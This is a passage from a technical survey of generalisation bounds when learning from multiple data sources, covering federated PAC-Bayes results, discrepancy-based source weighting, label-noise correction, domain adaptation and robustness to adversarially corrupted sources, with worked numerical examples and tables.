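Neural networks have far larger KL terms than these examples, so their bounds depend heavily on the prior. In *Federated Learning with Nonvacuous Generalisation Bounds*, Jobic, Haddouche and Guedj (2023) trained networks with about 1.2 million weights on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They divided the images among 100 clients, each with 54 examples of every digit. The clients trained with clipped log loss, and the bounds on classification error hold with 94% confidence.

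One version used a random prior. The other learned the prior from half of the data and used the remaining half for the posterior and its certificate. The table gives results for the simpler of the two training objectives.

| Prior | Data held by | Bound on error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | One learner | 0.330 | 0.141 |
| Random | 100 clients | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| Learnt | One learner | 0.028 | 0.023 |
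| Learnt | 100 clients | 0.039 | 0.030 |

Using half of the data to learn the prior was clearly worthwhile. The KL term was about 4,900 nats with a random prior and one learner, and less than a thousandth of the number of observations with a learnt prior. Keeping the data with the clients raised the bound by about one percentage point when the prior was learnt. The two federated rows use different settings for the KL penalty during training, each chosen because it gave better results with that prior.

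Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Can Federated Learning Match Centralized Learning?* that federated learners are unavoidably at some disadvantage to centralised learners with equal resources. In their analysis, only more clients or more data per client can close the gap, not larger models or more rounds of communication, and more data per client is more efficient. The learnt-prior results above fit the claimed disadvantage. The random-prior results don't, since the federated test error was slightly lower, but the learning rates differed and this was a single experiment.

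Jobic and colleagues also gave each client images of only a few digits. Each client then adapted the shared model to its own data and computed its own bound. With a learnt prior, these bounds averaged 0.112 and ranged from 0.054 to 0.222, while test errors averaged 0.050. With a random prior, the average bound was 0.680. Each bound was computed from only a few hundred images, so a tight bound depended mostly on the shared prior.

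They give a joint guarantee only when all clients have the same distribution. This condition is stricter than necessary for a single shared posterior. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, assumes only that the observations are independent, and defines the risk as an average over their distributions, which may differ. The weighted bound also holds for clients with different distributions, but it limits only their average error, not the error of each client.

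Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated PAC-Bayesian Learning on Non-IID data*, state a bound on the clients' average risk with a KL term of $\sum_k\alpha_k\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_k\,\|\,\pi_k)$, where client $k$ has weight $\alpha_k$ and its own prior $\pi_k$ and posterior $\rho_k$. This term is correct if all the clients share one prior and one posterior. With separate ones, the change of measure applies to all the clients' parameters jointly, and the penalty is the unweighted sum $\sum_k\mathrm{KL}(\rho_k\,\|\,\pi_k)$. For ten clients with equal weights, the printed term is ten times too small.

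This error affects one of Zhao and colleagues' main conclusions, that their complexity term shrinks as the number of clients rises from 10 to 50. But if every client overfits its own data by the same amount, averaging over more clients does not reduce the overfitting. With the correct sum, the gap stays roughly constant when each client has the same amount of data.

Their best results also come from having each client replace its prior with the previous round's posterior. With equal client sizes, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51% to 84%. But the updated prior depends on the data used to compute the bound, so the theorem does not apply to those models.

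*Lessons from Generalization Error Analysis of Federated Learning* (2023) derives a bound that accounts for repeated communication, with KL terms averaged over clients and rounds. The bound helps explain how the number of rounds affects generalisation, but Jobic and colleagues report that it is vacuous for a classification task. *Personalized Federated Learning of Probabilistic Models* (2024) trains models by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound on the clients' average true loss, and gives bounds for new clients.

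### What the bound certifies

The bound limits the average risk of individual models drawn from $\rho$. It also holds for the risk of their averaged prediction if the loss is convex in the prediction, as log loss and squared error are. For classification error, Germain and colleagues note that a majority vote can have up to twice the risk of a randomly drawn model.

A more serious limitation is that the bound applies to $\sum_k\alpha_k R_k$, the risk on the weighted mixture of sources, not the risk on the target. Pooling has the smallest gap in the running example, but it gives A, the target, only 1/11 of the weight, so a mixture risk of 0.09 could mean an error rate of 0.99 on A and zero on B.

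Choosing the weights to minimise the bound, as *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* proposes for combining sources, can make this worse. Suppose a model has an empirical error of 0.20 on A and 0.10 on B, with $\kappa = 8$. Even without a penalty for choosing the weights from the data, this rule gives A a relative weight of only about 3%, because B is larger and easier to predict. The resulting bound of 0.24 is the lowest available, but the error it bounds is almost entirely the error on B.

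## Error bounds when sources differ from the target or are adversarial

To bound the risk on the target, written $R_T$, the learner has to know how far each source can be from it. The *discrepancy* of source $k$ is the largest gap between its risk and the target's, over all parameter values:

$$d_k = \sup_\theta \big|R_k(\theta) - R_T(\theta)\big| .$$

At every $\theta$, $R_T(\theta) \le R_k(\theta) + d_k$. Averaging this over the sources with weights $\alpha_k$ and adding it to the PAC-Bayes bound for the weighted posterior gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $\rho$,

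$$\mathbb{E}_\rho R_T \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\rho \hat R_\alpha + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8n_{\text{eff}}} + \sum_k \alpha_k d_k .$$

The new term does not depend on $\rho$, so for fixed relative weights the weighted posterior still minimises the bound. The new term also does not shrink as data accumulate.

At the best $\lambda$, the terms after the empirical risk sum to a penalty of $\sqrt{\kappa/(2n_{\text{eff}})} + \sum_k\alpha_k d_k$, where $\kappa$ is the numerator of the second term. Suppose $\kappa$ is again 8, with 20 observations from A, which has no discrepancy, and 200 from B.

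| $d_B$ | Penalty, A alone | Penalty, pooling | Best share for B | Penalty at best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.447 | 0.135 | 0.91 | 0.135 |
| 0.1 | 0.447 | 0.226 | 0.85 | 0.223 |
| 0.4 | 0.447 | 0.498 | 0.44 | 0.434 |
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.589 | 0 | 0.447 |

Pooling A and B beats using A alone when $d_B$ is below 0.344. Above that, giving B less weight than pooling does still helps a little, until $d_B$ reaches 0.447, the sampling penalty for A alone. Beyond that, minimising the bound gives B no weight, however large B is.

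The extra term also corrects the rule from *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* of choosing weights to minimise the bound. In the earlier example, that rule gave A only about 3% of the weight. If $d_B = 0.4$, the corrected rule gives A a third, and the bound rises from 0.24 to 0.58 but now applies to the target.

### The weights that minimise the bound

The best weights have a simple form. Write $S = \sqrt{\sum_k\alpha_k^2/n_k}$, so that the penalty is $\sqrt{\kappa/2}\,S + \sum_k\alpha_kd_k$. At the minimum, shifting a little weight between two sources in use cannot change the penalty, so its derivative is the same for each of them:

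$$d_k + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2}}\;\frac{\alpha_k}{n_k S} = \mu .$$

Multiplying by $\alpha_k$ and summing shows that $\mu$ is the minimised penalty itself. Since $w_k = \lambda\alpha_k/n_k$, the likelihood weights satisfy

$$w_k \;\propto\; \max(\mu - d_k,\,0), \qquad \sum_k n_k \max(\mu-d_k,\,0)^2 = \frac{\kappa}{2} .$$

The likelihood weight falls linearly as the discrepancy grows and reaches zero when the discrepancy equals the total penalty $\mu$. For $d_B = 0.4$, $\mu$ is 0.434, so B's weight relative to A's is $(0.434 - 0.4)/0.434 = 0.078$. B's 200 measurements then carry about as much weight as 16 of A's.

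Unlike the bound, the optimal-weight law, $w^* = d/(2nD+d)$ for a model with $d$ parameters, never gives a source zero weight. When two sources have the same mismatch, the law gives the larger one less weight per observation, whereas the bound weights observations from both equally.

The two criteria also respond differently to a growing source. If B's share $\alpha_B$ stays fixed, $w_B = \lambda\alpha_B/n_B$ falls as $1/n_B$, which is the rate in the optimal-weight law. But the share that minimises the bound rises with $n_B$, so the weight falls only as $1/\sqrt{n_B}$. With $d_B = 0.4$:

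| $n_B$ | Best share for B | Weight on B, relative to A | Borrowed sample size | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.078 | 16 | 0.434 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.039 | 78 | 0.416 |
| 20,000 | 0.94 | 0.015 | 292 | 0.406 |

The borrowed sample size grows without limit here, whereas it would level off under the optimal-weight law, because the bound adds A's sampling error and B's bias as if both were at their worst. When B is very large, the penalty is $0.447(1-\alpha_B) + 0.4\,\alpha_B$. This is linear in $\alpha_B$, so nearly all the weight goes to the source with the smaller coefficient, which is B. The optimal-weight law minimises squared error, which adds the squares of the two terms, so the best $\alpha_B$ lies between 0 and 1.

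This can lead to bad weights. Suppose the learner counts a prediction as wrong when it misses the measurement by more than one unit, and B is 0.5 too high. The discrepancy is then 0.175. The bound gives B 79% of the total weight, about 20 times as much per observation as the optimal-weight law gives it. The resulting estimate's expected error rate is 0.038 above the best possible, compared with 0.012 from A alone and 0.010 under the law. B gets so much weight because the bound's term for A's small sample is 0.447, although that small sample raises the expected error rate by only 0.012.

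### Estimating the discrepancy from trusted data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, built a practical method on a bound of this kind. The learner has a small trusted sample from the target and estimates each discrepancy by its empirical version,

$$\hat d_k = \sup_\theta \big|\hat R_k(\theta) - \hat R_T(\theta)\big| .$$

For binary classification there is a neat way to compute it. A classifier's error on the source is one minus its error on the same source with all the labels flipped. If the model family also contains the opposite of every classifier, then

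$$\hat d_k = 1 - \min_\theta\big[\hat R_k^{\text{flipped}}(\theta) + \hat R_T(\theta)\big] .$$

The learner flips the source's labels, merges the result with the trusted sample, and trains a classifier on the mixture. If the source resembles the target, the flipped labels contradict the trusted ones and no classifier can fit both, so a classifier that does fit both indicates that the source and target differ strongly. Konstantinov and Lampert minimise squared loss instead of the number of errors because finding the exact minimum of the latter is usually too hard.

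The method then chooses the relative weights that minimise

$$\sum_k\alpha_k\hat d_k + c\,\sqrt{\sum_k\frac{\alpha_k^2}{n_k}} ,$$

and trains on the weighted loss. This is the penalty from above with a tuning constant $c$ in place of $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$, so the solution has the same form. A very large $c$ pools everything. As $c$ goes to zero, all the weight goes to the closest source, which is the trusted sample itself if the learner includes it among the sources. Cross-validation on the trusted sample picks $c$.

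The supporting theorem covers the parameter $\hat\theta$ that minimises the weighted empirical loss. For losses between 0 and 1 and weights fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_T(\hat\theta) \le \min_\theta R_T(\theta) + 2\sum_k\alpha_kd_k + 4\sum_k\alpha_k\mathcal{R}_k + 6\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{eff}}}} .$$

The *Rademacher complexity* $\mathcal{R}_k$ measures how well the model's losses on source $k$ can match random signs, and is larger for more flexible models. The discrepancy counts twice because the proof compares the target with the sources twice, once for the best parameter and once for the chosen one.

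These constants make the theorem hard to use as a certificate. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is $8.9/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, so bringing it below 0.1 takes about 7,900 effective observations. The complexity term is worse because it averages the complexities of the sources. A thousand sources of 100 observations each have the same complexity term as one source of 100, so the bound does not reflect much of the benefit of combining them. The theorem also requires fixed weights, but the method computes them from the training data.

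### Why an estimated discrepancy cannot tighten the guarantee

There is a more basic obstacle. Suppose the learner wants a guaranteed bound and has only A's 20 measurements from which to estimate $d_B$. By the definition of $\hat d_B$, at every $\theta$

$$(1-\alpha_B)\hat R_A + \alpha_B\hat R_B + \alpha_B\hat d_B \;\ge\; \hat R_A .$$

To be safe, the learner must also add a margin for the sampling error in $\hat d_B$. This margin includes an allowance for A's sampling error that must cover every $\theta$ at once, so it is at least about 0.447 in the example. The weighted risk then contributes at least $0.447(1-\alpha_B)$ to the sampling penalty and the discrepancy at least $0.447\,\alpha_B$, which add up to 0.447. The bound can therefore never be better than the one for A alone, however large B is and however similar the two samples look.

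An upper limit on $d_B$ therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as earlier studies or knowledge of how the instruments work, if it is to improve the guarantee. Estimated discrepancies can still help the learner find a better model. They just can't certify that it is better using the same few target observations. (A learner can still use B to build the prior and certify the result on A, which requires no discrepancy at all.)

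The estimates are also biased upwards. A flexible classifier can partly fit even contradictory labels in a small sample, so $\hat d_k$ is positive even for a perfect source, while the trusted sample's discrepancy from itself is exactly zero. If the bias is similar for all sources, their ranking is unaffected, but they all look worse relative to the trusted sample than they are. A larger $c$, chosen by cross-validation, may compensate for this.

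### Reviews and animal photographs

Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on Amazon reviews of 957 products, where the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Each product in turn was the target, with 100 trusted reviews, and every other product supplied 100 more. The average error rates were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Discrepancy weights | 28.9% |
| Features standardised within each product, then merged | 29.8% |
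| Trusted reviews only | 30.1% |
| All reviews merged | 31.2% |
| Median of the products' predicted probabilities | 32.5% |
| Geometric median of the products' models | 32.9% |
| Robust loss on merged reviews | 35.3% |

Merging all the data made the results worse. The method's gain of 1.2 points over the trusted reviews alone is well above the standard errors of about 0.2 points, but it is small given that the method used almost a thousand times as much data.

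A second set of experiments used 37,322 photographs of animals and 85 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the animal is black. The images formed 60 groups of 500, with 7,322 left for testing. One group was trusted, and some of the other 59 were corrupted in one of six ways, including shuffled labels, blurred images and swapped colour channels. The next table gives the number of combinations of attribute and corruption, out of 510, in which the method did significantly better than a simple alternative.

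| Corrupted groups, of 59 | Better than trusted data only | Better than merging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 | 115 |
| 30 | 487 | 370 |
| 50 | 442 | 468 |
| 59 | 0 | 484 |

With all 59 groups corrupted, the method performed as well as using the trusted data alone, which is the best one could hope for. In comparisons with seven alternatives, it was significantly worse only once. It also kept working when most of the groups were corrupted, unlike median-based methods, which need a majority of groups to be uncorrupted because they don't use a trusted sample.

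The corruptions were fairly crude and were not designed to defeat the method. A difference counted as significant only if it exceeded the sum of the two methods' standard deviations, so "not significantly worse" is a weak claim. With ten blurred groups, the method was never significantly better than merging all the data.

If the sources can't share their data, each can compute its own discrepancy from a copy of the trusted sample, but a malicious source could report zero. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest verifying the computation with secure hardware or having the learner compute the discrepancy from gradients that the source sends. Neither would stop a source from using false data in the calculation.

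### Weights for single robot demonstrations

A source can contain both useful and useless records, and a single discrepancy for the whole source cannot distinguish them. *BEACON* (Zhang, Qi and Yang, 2026) weights short segments of robot demonstrations individually. A robot arm learns to imitate 500 demonstrations from a simulator and 20 to 40 from the target setting, which is either a simulator with a different appearance or a real robot.

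Zhang and colleagues start from the Best-Effort Adaptation bound of Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri, which gives every record its own weight $q_i$ and increases with the discrepancy, the unevenness of the weights and their distance from a set of reference weights. They use the target demonstrations alone as the reference, which makes the bound nearly useless as a guarantee. It contains six times the total absolute difference between the learner's weights and the reference weights. If the weights sum to one and the source gets a share $s$, this term is at least $12s$, which exceeds 1 once the source has more than a twelfth of the weight.

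The training method keeps the general form of the bound but replaces most of its parts. It measures discrepancy as the average distance from a source segment to its nearest target segments, using the features that the robot's network computes. Training alternates between updating the network and updating the weights. The table shows average scores over three tasks, where 1 means success every time.

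| Method | New textures | New textures and viewpoint | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target demonstrations only | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Fixed mixture of source and target | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| One tuned weight for all source data | 0.45 | 0.27 | not tested |
| Best method that aligns features | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| BEACON | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

A version with separate weights for two simulated sources scored 0.83 on the real robot, using the same total number of source demonstrations. The difference from 0.79 is probably small enough to be chance, since the scores appear to come from about 20 trials per task.

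In an ablation on block stacking, the robot succeeded 37% of the time under the stricter criterion when all source data shared one tuned weight. The rate rose to 51% with individual weights but the same discrepancy score for every source segment, and to 60% when the scores were individual too. So less than half of the improvement depends on telling segments apart by their discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not linked their feature distance to the discrepancy in the theory. The results are good evidence for individual weights, but they don't test the bound.

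### When the learner knows the kind of error

A discrepancy counts every difference between source and target as harmful, which is too pessimistic if the learner knows how the source was corrupted. Scott and Zhang (2019), in *Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions*, consider binary labels that flip at random with known probabilities. If source $k$ flips both labels with probability $\eta$, its risk under classification error is $R_k = \eta + (1-2\eta)R_T$. The best classifier is the same on source and target, yet the discrepancy can be as large as $\eta$.

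The learner can remove the bias by changing the loss. Let $\ell(y)$ be the loss when the label is $y$, and let $-y$ be the other label. The corrected loss

$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(y) - \eta\,\ell(-y)}{1-2\eta}$$

has the right expected value, because averaging it over the random flip gives back $\ell(y)$. Noisy sources then contribute more variance but no bias. For flip probabilities $\eta_k^+$ and $\eta_k^-$ that differ between the two labels, the bound of Scott and Zhang is proportional to

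$$\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k^2 v_k^2}{n_k}}, \qquad v_k = \frac{1+|\eta_k^+-\eta_k^-|}{1-\eta_k^+-\eta_k^-} .$$

The bound is smallest when $\alpha_k$ is proportional to $n_k/v_k^2$, so the likelihood weight is proportional to $1/v_k^2$. A source in which a quarter of the labels are wrong has $v_k = 2$ and gets a weight of $1/4$, however large it is. A source with the right mean and twice the assumed noise gets the same weight for the same reason.

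The choice of weights matters most when a few sources are very noisy. Scott and Zhang consider ten sources of 100 records each, where nine have 1% of their labels wrong and the tenth has 49%. The best weights give the tenth source about $1/2400$ the weight of each other source, which makes the bound almost 15 times smaller than with equal weights. The main obstacle is that the learner has to know the probabilities that labels are flipped, and the flips may depend only on the record's label.

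Even when noisy sources share a best classifier, it is expensive to confirm that a classifier is nearly the best on each of them. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study a learner who wants an error within $\gamma$ of the best possible on each of $k$ sources. Let $v$ be the *VC dimension* of the classifiers, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. Without noise, the total number of records needed is of order $(v+k)/\gamma$. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, it is at least of order

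$$\frac v\gamma + k\,\min\left\{\frac{1}{\gamma^2},\,\frac v\gamma\right\} .$$

With ten sources, $v = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, these come to 101,000 and 200,000 records, leaving out constants. Learning each source separately would take about a million, so sharing reduces the number of records needed in both cases. In the noisy case, half of the records go towards checking the classifier on each source, and sharing saves no records if $v$ is below $1/\gamma$.

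### When the target has no labels

A learner without any labelled target data cannot compute even an empirical discrepancy. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, show how much it can still learn from unlabelled data. Draw two classifiers independently from $\rho$. With two possible labels, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. Their average error is therefore half the probability $D$ that they disagree, plus the probability $J$ that both are wrong:

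$$\mathbb{E}_\rho R = \tfrac12 D(\rho) + J(\rho) .$$

This holds for the target and for the weighted mixture of sources. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho R_T \le \mathbb{E}_\rho R_\alpha + \tfrac12\big|D_T(\rho) - D_\alpha(\rho)\big| + \big|J_T(\rho) - J_\alpha(\rho)\big| .$$

The learner can estimate both disagreement probabilities without labels. If two random classifiers disagree on 10% of the source images and 30% of the target images, the mismatch adds 0.1 to the bound.

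Earlier bounds used the largest difference in disagreement over all pairs of classifiers. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) proves that the average over $\rho$ is never larger than this maximum, and extends the analysis to mixtures of sources. Differences can cancel in a mixture, so $D_\alpha$ may match $D_T$ even if the classifiers disagree more often on one source than on the target and less often on another.

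The last term is the bound's weak point, because estimating it requires labels from the target as well as the sources, and it can contain all of the mismatch. Suppose two hospitals have identical patients but record the diagnosis with opposite codes. The disagreement term is then zero, even though a classifier that is always right at one hospital is always wrong at the other. The disagreement term is also zero if $\rho$ concentrates on a single classifier, whatever the sources. A small disagreement term is therefore reassuring only if there are other reasons to think that the same inputs have the same labels in the sources and the target.

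The 2017 paper also gives a bound with a different structure, the sum of three terms. The first is the classifiers' disagreement on the target. The second is a measure of source error multiplied by a ratio that grows as the distributions diverge. The third covers the part of the target that lies outside the source. The bound shows that the source must cover most of the target to be useful.

Forecasters face a similar problem because they see new inputs before the outcomes. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, extend the disagreement bound to dependent observations and use its mismatch term to restrain updates to a forecasting model. They note that the joint-error term cannot be estimated without target labels. For forecasts, they replace the yes-or-no disagreement with a measure of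 how far predictions differ, so the resulting quantity guides training but does not bound the error.

If the learner cannot estimate the discrepancy from data, it can still report the bound for a range of assumed values. In the running example, pooling gives a lower bound than A alone if $d_B$ is below 0.344. With no data from A, the penalty is $0.141 + d_B$, and more data from B can remove only the 0.141.

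### Learning from sources that an adversary controls

So far each source has had a fixed distribution, even if it was a bad one. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, study a harder problem, which works like a game:

1. Each of $K$ sources draws $n$ independent records from the target distribution.
2. An adversary, who knows the data, the distribution and the learning method, replaces the records of $b$ sources with anything at all.
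3. The learner receives all $K$ datasets, without knowing which are corrupt, and chooses a model.

The learner has no trusted sample, so the fraction of corrupt sources, $\varepsilon = b/K$, must be below one half.

If the adversary could instead change a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records in a single dataset, no amount of data would let the learner approach the best possible error. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that learning does succeed when the corruption is confined to whole sources, for any model whose empirical risks converge to the true risks at every $\theta$ together. Let $s_n$ be a limit on the gap between the two risks in a source of $n$ records. The learner first filters the sources:

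1. For every pair of sources, compute the empirical discrepancy, the largest difference between their empirical risks at any $\theta$.
2. Keep a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the others is below a threshold of about $2s_n$.
3. Merge the sources that remain and choose the model with the lowest average loss.

Honest sources are all within $s_n$ of the true risk, so they are within $2s_n$ of one another and pass the filter. A corrupt source may pass too, but only if it is close to at least one honest source, because honest sources are the majority. Its empirical risk is then within $3s_n$ of the truth at every $\theta$. The adversary can therefore do only limited damage, and the limit shrinks as the sources grow. The chosen model's risk exceeds the best possible by at most

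$$2\,s_{(K-b)n} + 6\,\varepsilon\, s_n .$$

For many models $s_n$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so apart from logarithmic factors the rate is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(K-b)\,n}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt n} .$$

The first term is the usual rate for learning from all the honest data. The second comes from corrupt sources whose deviations are too small to distinguish from the sampling error of a single source. The learner does not need to know $\varepsilon$, and it achieves the usual rate if no source is corrupt.

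This result assumes that the adversary's sources are fixed before anyone sees the data. An adversary who can see all the datasets before choosing which to corrupt is stronger, since it can remove the most informative ones. Against this adversary, the second term becomes $\varepsilon^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. Konstantinov and colleagues believe that the fourth root is an artifact of their proof.

They also conclude that honest parties gain from sharing data even if some participants are malicious. This is true of the rates when $\varepsilon$ is small, but with the constants included, the bound guarantees little gain. For ten hospitals with 200 records each, the table gives the part of the bound that remains even for the simplest model, at 95% confidence.

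| Who shares | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|
| One honest hospital on its own | 0.58 |
| Ten hospitals, one corrupt | 0.44 |
| Ten hospitals, two corrupt | 0.69 |

With two corrupt hospitals, the bound is worse than for a single honest hospital alone. Bringing the last figure below 0.1 would take about 9,500 records per hospital. These are upper limits, so the actual errors may be far smaller.

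The filter with its theoretical threshold is also very permissive. Suppose some of the hospitals report values that are all 0.5 too high, which produces a discrepancy of 0.175 under the one-unit loss from earlier. With 200 records per hospital, the threshold is at least 0.78, so the filter keeps the bad hospitals. It would need about 3,900 records from each hospital to exclude them reliably, whereas a direct comparison of the averages shows an offset of seven standard errors with 200. In practice, a learner should set the threshold from the observed spread of the sources, although the guarantee then no longer holds.

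### Why merging the records first fails

Filtering works only because the learner knows which source each record came from. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that if the learner merges the records, an adversary can force an error above $\varepsilon/(8(1-\varepsilon))$ with probability greater than $1/20$, whatever method the learner then uses. This holds for any number of records, even if some classifier in the model makes no errors.

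The construction uses two classifiers that agree on a common type of case and disagree on a rare one. Suppose that two of ten hospitals are corrupt, each hospital has 200 records, and the rare type makes up an eighth of the population. The eight honest hospitals have about 200 rare cases among their 1,600 records, all correctly labelled. The adversary controls the other 400 records and uses 200 of them to report rare cases with the wrong label. The merged data then contain about 200 rare cases with each label, so the learner can only guess which classifier is correct.

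Eight hospitals each have about 25 rare cases with one label, and the other two each have about 100 with the opposite label. Because the datasets are separate, a majority vote among the hospitals is enough to find the correct label.

The theorem covers every method that treats the data as one collection, including ordinary pooling and bounding the loss on each record. Bounding the loss doesn't help because no single record looks absurd. Unequal fixed weights make some use of the sources, but help only if the corrupt sources happen to get low weights.

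### Why each source must be large

Konstantinov and colleagues show that, whatever method the learner uses, the adversary can force an error above $\varepsilon/(8n)$ with probability greater than $1/20$. This bound does not depend on the number of sources, so adding more sources of the same size does not lower it.

Very rare cases do not appear in most small sources. Suppose there are 100 sources with 20 records each, a fifth of the sources are corrupt, and a rare type of case makes up 1.25% of the population. Only about 22% of the honest sources, or about 18 of the 80, contain a rare case. The adversary can make 18 of its 20 sources look just like these, but with the wrong label on the rare cases. The vote on that label is then tied, and it would also be tied with 10,000 sources. If each source had 2,000 records, nearly every honest source would contain rare cases and the honest majority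 would win.

This lower limit falls as $\varepsilon/n$, while the filter's guarantee falls only as $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a proof by Yin and colleagues that the slower rate is unavoidable when estimating the mean of a normal distribution. A corrupt hospital can report an average that is one standard error, or $1/\sqrt n$, too high without looking unusual. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the hospitals do this, the overall average moves by $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$.

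The amount of corruption that makes data useless depends on how fine a distinction the learner wants to make. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) considers samples that each have their own probability of corruption. In one of its proofs, an adversary can remove all information from a sample about which of several candidate parameter values is true if the sample's corruption probability is at least $1 - e^{-\Delta\sqrt p}$, where $p$ is the number of dimensions and $\Delta$ sets how far apart the candidates are. In one dimension, this threshold is 63% when $\Delta = 1$ but under 10% when $\Delta = 0.1$. A source with a 10% chance of corruption per record can therefore help the learner make a rough estimate but be useless for refining it.
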